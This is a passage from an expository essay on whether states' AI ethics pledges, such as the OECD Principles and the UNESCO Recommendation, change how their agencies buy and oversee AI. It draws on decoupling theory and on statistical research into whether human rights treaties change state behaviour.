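# Do National AI Ethics Commitments Change What States Do?

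## What states have pledged about AI, and how a pledge can fail to change practice

An AI ethics commitment is a state's public pledge about how people should build or use artificial intelligence (AI). It may be an international text that many governments endorse, a set of principles that one government writes for itself, or a treaty. Many governments began making these commitments in the late 2010s, while their own agencies were adopting software that sorts and scores people to help decide which benefit claims to investigate, which visa applications to recheck, and where to send patrols. Almost every state has now made at least one commitment.

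A state can commit to ethical AI without changing what its agencies do. A minister can endorse fairness at a conference in Paris while an agency back home buys a scoring system that nobody has tested. Human rights treaties show the same pattern. Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer (2008), in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, found that by 2002 about two thirds of the world's most abusive governments had ratified the convention against torture. Human rights researchers have long asked why states sign such treaties and what effect, if any, signing has.

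Their concepts also apply to AI, with one large difference. Human rights treaties bind the states that ratify them, but nearly all AI commitments are soft law, meaning rules or principles that states endorse without taking on a legal duty. The main exception among international texts, the Council of Europe's AI convention, dates only from 2024.

### The OECD AI Principles

The first agreement between governments on AI was the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), known as the OECD AI Principles. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a group of 38 mostly wealthy democracies that compare and coordinate their economic policies. Its ministers adopted the text on 22 May. According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the initial 42 signatories were the OECD's 36 members at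 the time and six other countries, including Argentina, Brazil and Romania. A month later, G20 leaders, including those of China and Russia, welcomed principles taken from the same text. The OECD now counts 47 adherents. Its council updated the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the wider text in May 2024, largely to cover generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

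An OECD recommendation has no legal force. The OECD describes it as a "political commitment" and expects adherents to do their best.

The text sets out five principles for everyone involved with AI: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. It also makes five recommendations for national policy, on research funding, digital infrastructure, regulation, skills and international cooperation. These recommendations address governments as funders, regulators and educators, and none of them covers the systems that agencies buy for their own use.

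The duties apply to governments that use AI because "AI actors" include any organisation that deploys or operates it. A tax office that runs a fraud model is an AI actor, just as a company would be. It should give people harmed by an output enough information to challenge it, and have some way to override, repair or retire a system that misbehaves. It should also keep records of data and decisions so that others can trace what happened, and manage risks at every stage of the system's life. Most of these duties carry a qualifier, such as "as appropriate" or "consistent with the state of the art", so an official who had done little could mount a fair defence by citing the qualifiers alone.

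### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, produced a far more detailed text with many more adopters. According to a UNESCO brochure, its 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021 by acclamation, meaning without a counted vote. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) records that 102 member states sent representatives to that year's drafting meetings, so about 90 governments adopted the text without sending a delegate to its final negotiations. The United States, which was not a UNESCO member at the time, attended as an observer.

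UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), as the organisation published it the following year, applies "on a voluntary basis". Within that limit it is much more pointed than the OECD text about governments as users. Paragraph 4 addresses member states in two roles, as regulators and as AI actors themselves, and later paragraphs follow a system from purchase to complaint:

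- States that acquire AI for sensitive fields such as policing, welfare, health care or the courts should have oversight authorities monitor its social and economic effects.
- Public authorities should assess existing and proposed systems openly. They should first ask whether AI is appropriate for the task at all, and governments should prohibit a use that would breach the state's human rights obligations.
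- Assessments should include external review, and authorities should go on monitoring the systems they have deployed.
- People should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to put their case to a named member of staff with the power to correct it.
- States should provide for audits, protect whistle-blowers, and investigate and redress harm.

A government that did all this would run its AI very differently from one that did none of it, but the provisions for checking compliance are weak. Member states monitor and evaluate their own policies "according to their specific conditions", and they "may wish to consider" an ethics commission or an observatory to do this. UNESCO offers methods and advice, including a readiness assessment for states that want one.

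### National principles

National principles are harder to summarise because there are so many. *From Principles to Process* (Yilma, 2025) cites an inventory by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch that listed 173 sets of AI ethics guidelines in January 2024, from companies and civil society groups as well as governments. Governments often put theirs inside a national AI strategy. Yilma counts close to a dozen African countries with such strategies, and a report to the OECD's council (OECD, 2024) found that 41 of the 46 states then adhering to the OECD's Principles had one.

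Most of these strategies match the OECD's headings, with research investment and skills among the priorities, and are mainly plans for a national economy. A few governments have set principles for their own officials. Denmark and Ireland, for instance, incorporated the OECD Principles into public-sector guidelines. In a 2023 white paper, the United Kingdom chose non-binding guidance over legislation.

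Yilma doubts that lists of principles can do much by themselves, drawing on a distinction from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A right normally implies that a particular person or body owes a duty, whereas a principle leaves open who must act and what they must do. "AI systems should be fair" gives no official a task, so nobody can point to an official who failed to perform it. Yilma concludes that principles will have no meaningful influence on policy without an institutional process behind them. Yilma bases this argument on a comparison with earlier "internet bills of rights", which flourished after the Snowden revelations of 2013 and then faded. Yilma did not measure what any government does with AI, so the conclusion is a reasonable forecast that still needs evidence from practice.

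### What would count as a change in practice

State practice is what government bodies do when they buy, deploy and oversee AI, rather than what they publish about it. Each activity leaves evidence that a researcher can look for.

If a pledge has changed procurement, there should be evidence in the contracts. An agency that intends to be accountable for an AI system needs terms that give it and its auditors the right to see the vendor's documentation and test results. It should also sometimes reject a product. A rejection is better evidence than a clause, because lawyers can easily paste a clause into every contract. But rejections are harder to find, since agencies seldom announce what they did not buy.

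For deployment, the relevant evidence is an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of the risks a system poses to people, which officials should complete before they switch the system on. The assessment's date and result matter as much as its existence. If an agency has assessed forty systems without changing or stopping any of them, either the systems it buys are unusually good or its assessments are a formality.

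Signs of oversight include audits, successful appeals, and algorithm registers, which are public lists of the algorithmic or AI systems a government uses. Because a register is itself a publication, it becomes evidence of practice only when someone compares it with the systems agencies actually run and counts what is missing.

The OECD's own measure of implementation captures little of this. Governments report their own AI policies through national contact points in a twice-yearly survey, and by January 2024 the database held 850 initiatives from adherents and the European Union. An initiative may be a strategy, a committee or a research fund, so the count is good evidence that governments write policies but doesn't show whether any agency has, for example, withdrawn a faulty model. The OECD takes the large number of initiatives as a demonstration of commitment, though it also describes mechanisms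 for monitoring and evaluating national strategies as "still rare".

### Decoupling

*Decoupling* is sociologists' term for a lasting gap between a policy that an organisation or state has formally adopted and what it does. The idea goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977). Researchers who watched organisations kept finding that staff broke the rules, managers left decisions unimplemented and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything. These findings conflicted with the accepted theory that organisations set up departments, job titles and procedures because these coordinate complicated work efficiently. Meyer and Rowan wanted to explain why organisations kept building more formal structure if it did not coordinate their work.

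Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy. People come to assume, for example, that a serious company has a personnel department and a research unit. Meyer and Rowan call such shared beliefs "myths" because people take them for granted without checking whether the structures improve the work, though the beliefs may be true. An organisation that conforms gains trust, resources and a better chance of survival, and it can defend itself against a charge of negligence. If the approved structure fits the daily work badly, managers keep the two separate. They also limit inspection, which would expose the mismatch, and rely on what Meyer and Rowan call a "logic of confidence and good faith".

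The point about inspection is the most important one for AI commitments. If states are decoupling their pledges from their practice, the drafters did not leave monitoring weak by mistake, because decoupling depends on weak monitoring. Self-evaluation under the UNESCO text and self-reporting to the OECD are what Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict. But they are weak evidence of decoupling, because sovereign states dislike outside inspection for many other reasons, and even governments that intend to comply tend to resist it.

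Twenty years later, Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997), in *World Society and the Nation-State*, extended the argument from organisations to countries. They imagine that an unknown society is discovered on an island. They predict it would soon have ministries, a census, a seat at the United Nations, economic statistics in standard form and a constitution full of rights. An observer could forecast all this without knowing anything about the islanders, because models of what a state should be already exist, and international organisations and professional advisers are ready to supply them.

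The islanders would find the models much easier to adopt than to operate, just as founding a ministry of education is easier than building schools. Meyer and colleagues describe how governments retreat in stages. A government that cannot change what happens in classrooms reorganises its ministry. If it cannot do that, it writes a plan, and if it cannot manage a plan, it puts the principle into a general statement of values. Cynicism follows, and leads mainly to more planning. A national AI strategy with a chapter on ethics is somewhere near the last of these stages. Decoupling, the gap between stated policy and practice, can occur without anyone lying, though the word is sometimes used as a polite term for hypocrisy.

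The UNESCO Recommendation was an example of decoupling on the day it was adopted. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that some of the states that agreed AI should not be used for mass surveillance were known to use it for that purpose.

A pledge can also fail when officials do exactly what the policy prescribes but the policy does not work. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell named this *means-ends decoupling* in 2012. Suppose a welfare agency has pledged human oversight and so requires a caseworker to review every fraud alert before the agency stops a payment. The caseworkers review every alert, but they have two minutes for each, cannot see why the software raised it, and confirm nearly all of them. The agency has followed its rule, but claimants are no safer than before. Meyer and Rowan partly anticipated the problem in 1977, when they remarked that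 decisions, if implemented at all, often have "uncertain consequences".

The two failures require different evidence and different remedies. Counting completed reviews will expose an agency that ignores its policy, but it won't reveal the failure at the welfare agency, which completes every review. Stricter enforcement may help at the agency that ignores its policy. At the welfare agency it can make the problem worse, because staff put their effort into whatever the inspectors count.

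### Three rival explanations

Decoupling describes the gap between commitments and practice, but it does not explain why states make commitments or why some later act on them. Research on human rights treaties offers three main explanations.

On the *world-polity explanation*, states adopt commitments because global models define what a proper state does, whether or not those states intend to keep the commitments or are able to. The island example illustrates this theory. Meyer and colleagues support it with cases in which countries in different circumstances changed in similar ways. Women's university enrolment rose quickly over the same period in almost all countries, rich and poor. In the 1950s UNESCO's statisticians decided to report school enrolments in blocks of six, three and three years so that their tables would be comparable. Many countries then organised their schools that way,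 generally without asking whether it suited them. If a reporting format can reshape school systems, a prestigious text on AI ethics can lead states to write national strategies that resemble it.

Under the *rational-signalling explanation*, states adopt commitments to send an audience a message or win a reward from it, and act on them only as far as doing so benefits them. Saudi Arabia is a plausible case. It joined the OECD Recommendation in June 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025), and in February 2026 it joined the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body hosted by the OECD. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia becomes member of OECD-hosted GPAI* lists attracting high-quality global investment as one aim of joining the partnership.

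A signal informs an audience only if an insincere sender would find it too burdensome to send. Endorsing a voluntary text takes almost no effort, and when all 193 members of an organisation have done it, an investor learns nothing about any one of them. Anyone who explains endorsements as signals must therefore show either that the audience is easily satisfied or that the state did something more demanding than sign.

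According to the *domestic-mobilisation explanation*, a commitment changes practice when courts, auditors, legislators, journalists or citizens at home can use it against the government, by embarrassing or overruling the ministers who signed it. Domestic opposition also affects who signs. Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that, among repressive governments, those with little to fear from domestic opponents ratify human rights treaties more readily than more constrained ones, because nobody can hold them to their word. Their own theory combines global norms, which create the pressure to ratify, with domestic politics, which determines how risky it is to ratify.

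| Explanation | Who adopts | When | Practice afterwards | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-polity | Nearly all states, whatever their use of AI or their ability to govern it | In a wave, soon after an international body issues a model text | Strategies, offices and plans multiply; purchases and deployments change slowly or not at all | Adoption confined to heavy users of AI or to states with a reward in view; prompt and widespread changes in practice |
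| Rational-signalling | States with an audience to persuade, such as investors, allies, donors or critics | When a reward is within reach or criticism is rising | Change in whatever the audience can see, for as long as it pays | Adoption with no audience or reward; costly changes out of the audience's sight, or changes that outlast the reward |
| Domestic-mobilisation | Many kinds of state, though governments that face strong courts and legislatures are warier of texts that opponents could enforce | When signing looks cheap, or when groups at home demand it | Change comes late, after a lawsuit, audit, inquiry or press campaign, and only where such bodies are independent | Equal change where nobody can challenge the government; successful challenges in which the commitment played no part |

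Some evidence fits more than one row. *The World Polity and Political Culture* describes how conforming to global models can itself bring a country foreign aid, loans and credit, and can signal to other nations that it has accepted its modern responsibilities. Saudi Arabia may have signed up to the OECD text to attract investors, or because countries with ambitions in AI now do so, or for both reasons. Its behaviour after the investment arrives, or fails to arrive, would be better evidence of its reasons than the accession itself.

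The last cell of the table contains the hardest test for domestic mobilisation. A court may stop a government algorithm under privacy law or the constitution without mentioning AI ethics. Domestic pressure has then changed practice, but the commitment did not cause the change. Private citizens ordinarily cannot sue on a voluntary UNESCO text, so soft law has to work indirectly. A legislator may write the principle into a statute, an auditor may adopt it as a standard, or a journalist may cite it when questioning a minister. A researcher needs to find one of these steps in the record before crediting the commitment.

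Comparing countries is less helpful here than it is with treaties. The UNESCO text had 193 adopters on its first day, which left almost no non-adopters to compare them with. The OECD Principles have both adherents and non-adherents, but the adherents are mostly rich democracies with courts and audit offices that long predate 2019. If their agencies handle AI more carefully, those institutions may be the reason. This is a *selection effect*, a difference between signers and non-signers that existed before signing and that observers mistake for an effect of signing. The more promising evidence comes from inside single governments, where one can see whether an agency changed a system after a pledge, who pressed it to do so, and whether they used the pledge.

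### States that cannot comply and states that will not

A simpler explanation, which all three accounts can leave out, is that a government meant what it signed but lacked the means to do it. *State capacity* is the staff, money, skills and lines of authority that a government needs to carry out its decisions. An impact assessment requires people who understand the model and the law, time before the launch date, and someone with the authority to say no. Many agencies are short of all of these.

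When the OECD sent a questionnaire to adherents' delegates in December 2023, some said their main difficulty was turning high-level principles into practical measures. They also mentioned limited technical knowledge and scarce resources. The adherents are members and partners of an organization of mostly rich countries, so these shortages are presumably worse among UNESCO's wider membership. The UNESCO text says that states will be at different stages of "readiness" and urges them to strengthen their institutions. The self-reports need some caution, because a government can use a shortage of resources as a respectable excuse for inaction.

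Scholars of treaties often mention inability and unwillingness to comply in the same sentence. Hafner-Burton and colleagues, for example, write of repressive governments that ratify without the "capacity or willingness" to comply. The two look alike in the statistics, since either way the state signed and its practice did not change. But they need different remedies, because training, money and a ready-made assessment method can change the conduct of a state that is unable to comply, while only pressure or reward will change that of an unwilling one.

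Several observations can help distinguish unwillingness from incapacity. One is whether a government does the easy parts of its commitment. Listing the systems already in use takes some clerical effort but no machine-learning expertise, so an agency that has the list and withholds it is unwilling. Another is which agencies fail to comply. Incapacity should affect more or less all agencies, and small, poor ones most. If a well-funded police force or intelligence service escapes assessment while the library service complies, somebody probably chose that. An agency that can specify, buy and run an elaborate fraud-detection system also has at least some of the skills it would need to examine it. The best test is whether practice changes after a government receives staff and money for oversight. If it doesn't, lack of capacity was not the main obstacle.

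It can be hard to separate a state that is unable to keep its pledge from one that chooses not to, because capacity is partly a result of earlier choices. A finance ministry that funds the purchase of AI but refuses to fund its evaluation has deliberately left the oversight office unable to do its job. The office experiences this as a shortage of people, but at cabinet level it is a decision, and the budget papers show who asked for the money and who turned the request down.

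## Human rights treaties: whether states behave better after ratifying

Researchers have records of human rights abuses and treaty ratifications for most countries over several decades, so they can test statistically whether ratifying a treaty changes what states do. The record of AI pledges is far too short for that. The treaty results are discouraging on the whole, though researchers disagree about how far to trust them. They argue mainly about how to measure abuse and which states to compare with those that ratified. Anyone measuring the effect of an AI pledge will face both problems.

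### Ratifiers and non-ratifiers compared

International lawyers long assumed that states mostly keep their treaties, but few tested this. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, tested it with data on 166 countries from 1960 to 1999, with 6,474 observations that each covered one country in one year. She distinguished compliance, which means that a state's conduct matches the treaty, from effectiveness, which means that the state behaves better than it would have without the treaty. For example, a country that never tortured anyone complies with the torture convention from the day it ratifies, even though the convention has not changed how it behaves.

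The study covers five areas of rights, and on every scale a lower score is better:

- **Genocide** runs from 0 to 5 according to the number of people killed in a year. Fewer than 300 deaths scores 0, and 256,000 or more scores 5. The data come from a research centre at the University of Maryland.
- **Torture** runs from 1 to 5. Hathaway's researchers scored it from the US State Department's annual country reports for 1985 to 1998, largely by looking for words such as "isolated", "common" and "widespread".
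- **Fair trials** run from 1 to 4. The researchers used the same reports, taking every third year, and checked ten elements such as the right to counsel and the presumption of innocence.
- **Civil liberty** is a rating from 1 to 7 by Freedom House, an American organisation that grades countries on political freedom.
- **Women's political equality** is simply the percentage of men in the national legislature.

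A second researcher rescored a random fifth of the reports to check the torture scores. Agreement between the two sets was 80% after correcting for chance, so the coding was fairly consistent. But the scores are based on what State Department officials wrote, which may differ from what happened to detainees.

Hathaway chose these areas partly because states can less easily claim that they were unable to comply. Apart from women's representation, the areas concern the conduct of the state's own police, soldiers and courts, which a government can control more easily than, say, pollution by private firms. A government's use of AI in its own agencies is also easier to control in this way.

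On a simple comparison, ratifiers had better average scores than non-ratifiers for every worldwide treaty. Lower scores are better. The gap was wide for civil liberty, where parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights averaged 3.77 and non-parties 4.66, but small for torture, where the averages were 2.70 and 2.76. Ratifiers did worse under some regional treaties. Members of the Organization of American States that had ratified its torture convention averaged 3.26, while those that had not averaged 2.96. States with terrible records also ratified treaties. About half the countries with no recorded genocide had ratified the Genocide Convention, as had 47% of those where genocide was killing between 64,000 and 128,000 people a year. In a later article for general readers, Hathaway (2003) listed Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey among the parties to the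 torture convention with documented records of horrific abuse.

These averages are evidence about compliance but can't show whether treaties change behavior, because rich democracies at peace tend to treat people better whether or not they ratify anything. Hathaway therefore compared each country's record with the one its circumstances would predict. The model controlled for wealth, population, democracy, trade, foreign aid, war and whether the regime was new. It also included the previous year's score, a general trend over time and, in most versions, a separate baseline for each country to allow for lasting differences between countries. Since a treaty might take effect slowly, the treaty variable counted the years since ratification.

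With these factors held constant, ratifiers no longer had an advantage. Of ten analyses of worldwide treaties, eight found no statistically significant difference and two found that ratifiers had worse records than predicted, one for genocide and one for torture. Of eleven analyses of regional treaties, five pointed to worse records among ratifiers. Two pointed to better records, but neither result persisted when Hathaway changed the details of the model.

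The "no difference" results are more secure than the "worse" ones. The torture result for the worldwide convention appeared only when the model left out separate national baselines, which suggests that countries with persistently bad records were ratifying, rather than that countries got worse after ratifying. The genocide result appeared only when the baselines were included. Full democracies, those with the top score on a ten-point scale, did better than predicted after ratifying some treaties, including the women's rights convention, but worse than predicted after ratifying the torture convention. Most of the encouraging results disappeared when the group included less complete democracies.

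Hathaway explains the pattern by arguing that a government gains credit for ratifying, and that this credit may relieve it of pressure to reform because hardly anyone monitors what it does next. This is a version of the rational-signalling explanation, and the regressions do not test it directly. She also says she cannot rule out the simpler possibility that governments with worse practices were more inclined to ratify.

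### Problems of timing and reporting

Two international lawyers, Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks, replied in *Measuring the Effects of Human Rights Treaties* (2003) that ratification is one moment in a long process by which a state absorbs a norm. A government may rewrite its police code to prepare for ratification, or ratify and rewrite the code ten years later. In either case, a model built around the ratification date will underestimate the treaty's effect. They also doubted the measures of abuse. Closed and brutal governments hide their abuses, so a state that begins to open up may look worse simply because outsiders can see more.

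Hathaway defended the statistical approach in a rejoinder, *Testing Conventional Wisdom* (2003), but the original article had already answered part of the criticism. It counted the years since ratification, which allows for effects that accumulate later but not for reforms made before ratification. While scoring the State Department reports, Hathaway also noticed that they tended to be more favorable to a country just after it ratified, which would hide a deterioration rather than create a false appearance of one. Greater openness should also have made ratifiers look worse under nearly every treaty, but they did not.

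That answer is reasonable but incomplete, because openness may grow for years after the State Department's initial leniency has worn off. Any comparison of governments' AI systems has the same problem. An agency that publishes an algorithm register and its test results will give journalists more failures to write about than an agency that publishes nothing.

### The separate effect of international civil society

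Three years after Hathaway's article, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, separated two influences that earlier work had run together: a government's own ratifications, and its citizens' links to international non-governmental organisations (INGOs) such as Amnesty International. They studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. Their outcome was a five-level score for killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, drawn mainly from State Department reports, with 5 for states where these abuses are rare and 1 for states that terrorise the whole population. In outline, the model was:

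score this year = *a* + *b*₁ (last year's score) + *b*₂ (treaties ratified) + *b*₃ (INGO memberships) + controls + error

The treaty variable counts how many of six core United Nations treaties the state has ratified. The INGO variable counts the international non-governmental organisations in which its citizens hold membership, 495 on average. The controls are income per head, democracy, population and trade. Because the scores are ranked levels rather than quantities, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui used ordered probit, which estimates how far each factor moves a state up or down an unobserved scale underlying the five levels.

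Each additional treaty lowered a state's score on that scale by 0.069, towards more repression, and each additional INGO membership raised it by 0.0003. At those rates, about 230 more memberships would offset one more treaty.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this the "paradox of empty promises". Governments ratify for appearances, knowing that the treaty bodies cannot punish them, and some use the treaties as cover while becoming more violent. They call this outcome "radical decoupling" because practice moves away from policy instead of merely failing to follow it. Yet even insincere ratifications help make human rights a standard that no government can openly reject, and activists then use it against governments, including those that never ratified. Guatemala illustrates the first half of the argument. It had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and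 1995.

The claim that treaties make things worse is the weaker part of the study. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui controlled for the year of each observation, the treaty effect halved and lost statistical significance, while the INGO effect remained. Tested separately, the children's rights convention appeared to do as much harm as the torture convention, even though the outcome measures killing and torture by the state. Governments adopted the children's convention in 1989 and nearly all of them ratified it within about a decade, so a variable for that treaty is almost the same as a variable for the 1990s. Anything else that lowered scores in that decade, such as new and unstable states or harsher reporting, would look like an effect of the treaty.

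One test for harsher reporting compared State Department reports on a random sample of 15 states from three years before they ratified the torture convention, the year they ratified it and three years after. Neither the number of words on torture nor the depth of the information rose consistently. This is some evidence that ratifying does not bring a state extra scrutiny, but the test could not detect a gradual tightening of reporting standards for all countries at once.

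The INGO result holds up in more tests, but it is still a correlation. A government that lets its citizens join hundreds of foreign organisations is probably less repressive than one that forbids it, and the model's measure of democracy may not fully capture that difference.

Eric Neumayer's *Do International Human Rights Treaties Improve Respect for Human Rights?* (2005) found that the effect of ratifying a treaty depends on the kind of state that ratifies it. Ratification rarely improves respect for rights in every kind of state, but improvement is more likely in more democratic countries and in those whose citizens take part in more international non-governmental organizations. In very autocratic states with weak civil society, ratification has no effect, and abuses sometimes increase. Simmons's *Civil Rights in International Law* likewise finds that treaties can influence rights in fluid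 political situations but do not transform autocracies.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, then asked whether the treaties help people under the worst governments, whom they were meant to protect. They extended the data to cover 182 states through 2003 and focused on the torture convention and the covenant on civil and political rights. Earlier studies, including their own, had been criticized for counting years since ratification, which assumes that a treaty's influence grows steadily. Governments may instead learn and build capacity unevenly, so Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui looked for effects both soon after ratification and long after it.

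Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that repressive governments were as likely to ratify as governments that protected rights reasonably well. For the most repressive governments, ratification mostly made no difference, even many years later. Democracy and civil society, which help to explain where treaties work, do not explain how these governments behave. It also did not help much when states gave the treaty committees more authority. These governments either had not accepted the norm or lacked the means to act on it, and the data do not show which.

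### Selection effects

Selection effects could distort all these studies. Imagine 100 states and a treaty that does nothing whatever. Fifty of the states respect rights, and 90% of them sign. The other fifty do not, and half of them sign. The result is:

| | Respect rights | Do not respect rights | Total | Share that respect rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 45 | 25 | 70 | 64% |
| Non-signers | 5 | 25 | 30 | 17% |

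The true effect of signing is zero, and the 47-percentage-point difference in good conduct in the last column arises because the treaty attracted states that already behaved well. An observer who compares only that column will mistake this difference for the effect of signing.

Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. Suppose that only half of the states that respect rights sign, perhaps because their courts would enforce the treaty, while 90% of the abusers do. Then 36% of signers respect rights, compared with 83% of non-signers, and the same ineffective treaty appears to make states behave worse. Hathaway worried about this possibility. So it is not obvious in advance which way selection biases the comparison for human rights treaties.

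To estimate a treaty's effect, researchers need to compare states that respected rights to a similar degree before ratifying. Adding the previous year's human rights score to a model does this roughly, but some reasons for ratifying can't be observed. For example, a new minister may intend to reform the police and also push through ratification, and databases don't record that intention.

Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) tests whether hidden differences between states explain why those that make a commitment tend to keep it. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, member states can promise not to restrict certain currency payments. Beth Simmons had found that states that made this promise were much less likely to impose restrictions, even after controlling for the obvious reasons they might do so. Von Stein modelled the decision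 to sign together with later conduct, so that hidden factors could influence both. After accounting for these factors, she found that the commitment itself did little to constrain states and mostly screened for those that were going to comply anyway.

Two later studies of human rights treaties used other corrections. Daniel Hill's *Estimating the Effects of Human Rights Treaties on State Behavior* (2010) matched ratifiers with non-ratifiers that had similar measurable characteristics. States that ratified the women's rights convention had better records than their matches, while states that ratified the torture convention or the civil and political covenant had worse ones. Yonatan Lupu's *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013) also tried to measure each state's inclination to sign, inferring it from the state's record of joining treaties, much as political scientists infer a legislator's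 leanings from votes. Among states with similar leanings, the benefit for women's rights remained, but the other two treaties had no significant effect.

Correcting for selection removed most of the harm and much of the benefit that earlier studies had attributed to treaties. The women's convention had the most favorable results in both studies.

### Stricter monitors

Even a perfect comparison group would not help if the meaning of the scores changed over time, and Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that it had. Standard indices suggested that governments around the world were no less repressive than in the 1970s. Fariss attributed this to monitors, who had begun to search harder for abuse, search in more places and count more kinds of conduct as abuse.

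Hathaway's torture scale shows how closer monitoring could make a country's score worse. A country gets a 3 if a report describes "some" allegations of torture and a 4 if it describes "numerous" allegations. Suppose a country's police mistreat the same number of prisoners in 1986 and 1998, but by 1998 several local organisations are collecting testimony. The report changes from "some" to "numerous" and the score worsens, although the police have not changed. If abuse falls while monitors grow stricter, the two trends can cancel out and leave the score flat.

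Fariss combined thirteen sources into one estimate for each country and year. *Treaties and Human Rights* (Chilton and Posner 2018) describes some of these sources as records of relatively objective events, such as whether a genocide took place, and others as judgements taken from annual reports. The model uses the event records as a baseline. If reports grow steadily harsher about countries whose event records have not worsened, the model treats the extra harshness as a change in the reporters and adjusts the scores.

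On Fariss's adjusted scores, human rights have improved, and the association between ratifying the torture convention and respect for rights changes from negative to positive. In Chilton and Posner's own figures, too, the result depends heavily on the measure. Parties to the convention did significantly worse than non-parties in a simple comparison using an older, unadjusted torture index, but the convention had a significant positive coefficient on Fariss's scores, even when the model included the country's score from the previous year.

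The obvious objection to this argument concerns its baseline. If mass killings become rarer while brutality in police stations continues unchanged, a model that uses the killings to fix its standard could wrongly register the difference as stricter reporting. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov criticised the model's specification in 2018 and said that it extrapolated from limited data. Fariss replied the next year in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*.

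In *The Right Accounting of Wrongs* (2023), Daniel Arnon, Peter Haschke and Baekkwan Park examined whether the drift came from the officials and activists who write the reports or from the academics who turn the reports into numbers. Their experiment found no sign that the academic coders had changed how they applied their rules, but their computer analysis of the texts did find bias from the monitoring and reporting. This supports Fariss's claim that the problem exists. It doesn't settle how large a correction is needed, and the sign of the treaty effect depends on that.

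### Improvement that began before ratification

If Fariss is right that conduct has improved, ratification may have played no part in the improvement. Chilton and Posner point out that treaties spread late in a much longer process. Democracy and literacy had been advancing for generations before any of the core treaties existed, and on Fariss's scores repression began to ease in the 1970s, before the torture convention opened for signature. States almost never withdraw from these treaties, so a state that joins is a non-party in its earlier years and a party in its later ones. Comparing parties with non-parties therefore partly compares recent years with earlier ones, and if conduct is improving anyway, some of that improvement will look like an effect of the treaty.

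Chilton and Posner first plotted the scores for the ten years before and after each ratification. Improvement generally started before ratification and did not speed up afterward. They then tested seven combinations of treaty and outcome, covering the torture convention, the civil and political covenant and the women's convention, using five statistical models for each that handle trends differently. Of the 35 results, five were positive and statistically significant. If the tests had been independent, chance would have produced one or two such results at the lenient threshold they used, and tests on slowly changing data produce false positives more often than that.

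To estimate how often such results would arise by chance, they randomly reassigned ratification dates among countries, keeping the true number of countries that had ratified each treaty in each year. They did this a thousand times for each of the five positive results. Only one of the five real estimates, the effect of the women's convention on women's political rights, was among the most extreme 10% when compared with the simulated estimates, and it was outside the most extreme 5%.

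This is strong evidence against the more confident claims that treaties work, but it does not show that treaties do nothing. One of the five models tests only for a change at the moment of ratification, and Chilton and Posner concede that it would miss effects that take time. They did not test whether treaties work only in certain countries, as Neumayer and Simmons claim. The improvement before ratification could also be partly due to the treaty if, as Goodman and Jinks suggested, governments reform in order to be ready to join. A graph of average scores cannot show whether governments reformed for that reason.

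Chilton and Posner are also wary of claims that ratification helps in certain countries. After the early studies found no benefit, others found benefits for some treaties in some places. For example, ratification appeared to help where legislatures could block the executive. Wade Cole found that it also appeared to help where the bureaucracy was capable, which fits the view that some states fail to comply because they are unable to. But a researcher who can choose among many treaties, outcomes and groups of countries will find some positive results by chance, and the sensible theories behind these findings are easy to supply afterwards.

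AI pledges are open to the same mistake. Governments were already writing AI strategies, hiring specialists and answering press stories about faulty algorithms before the OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019. An agency that started testing its systems in 2021 may have done so because of the Principles, or because of whatever led governments to adopt the Principles. The number of safeguards would rise after 2019 in either case, so a before-and-after comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

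### Treaties in other fields

Human rights may be an unusually hard area for treaties, because no other state loses money when a government abuses its own citizens. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) reviews 224 studies of treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, maritime affairs, security, trade and finance, and pools the results of the 82 better-quality ones. Only the trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects their drafters intended.

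Selection may again explain part of that success, as von Stein's work on the Monetary Fund suggests, and pooling studies does not remove a bias they share. But trade and finance also differ from human rights in ways that should matter. Other governments and firms notice violations quickly, lose from them and can retaliate. Hoffman and colleagues found that an enforcement mechanism was the only feature drafters can choose that had the potential to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. The OECD and UNESCO texts on AI have no such mechanism, so any pressure on a government to honour them has to come from elsewhere.

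## The Convention against Torture: why states join and where joining matters

The Convention against Torture legally binds its parties, but other states do almost nothing to enforce it, as with the voluntary texts on AI. Political scientists have long asked why governments join it and where joining makes a difference, and their answers draw on the competing world-polity, rational-signalling and domestic-mobilisation explanations.

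### What a state takes on by joining

The United Nations adopted the convention in December 1984, and it came into force in June 1987. It defines torture as severe physical or mental suffering that officials intentionally inflict or permit for a purpose such as obtaining a confession, punishing someone or intimidating them. A state that ratifies must make torture a crime, take effective steps to prevent it, teach police and prison staff about the ban, and compensate victims. It must also detain suspected torturers found on its territory and either extradite them or put them on trial.

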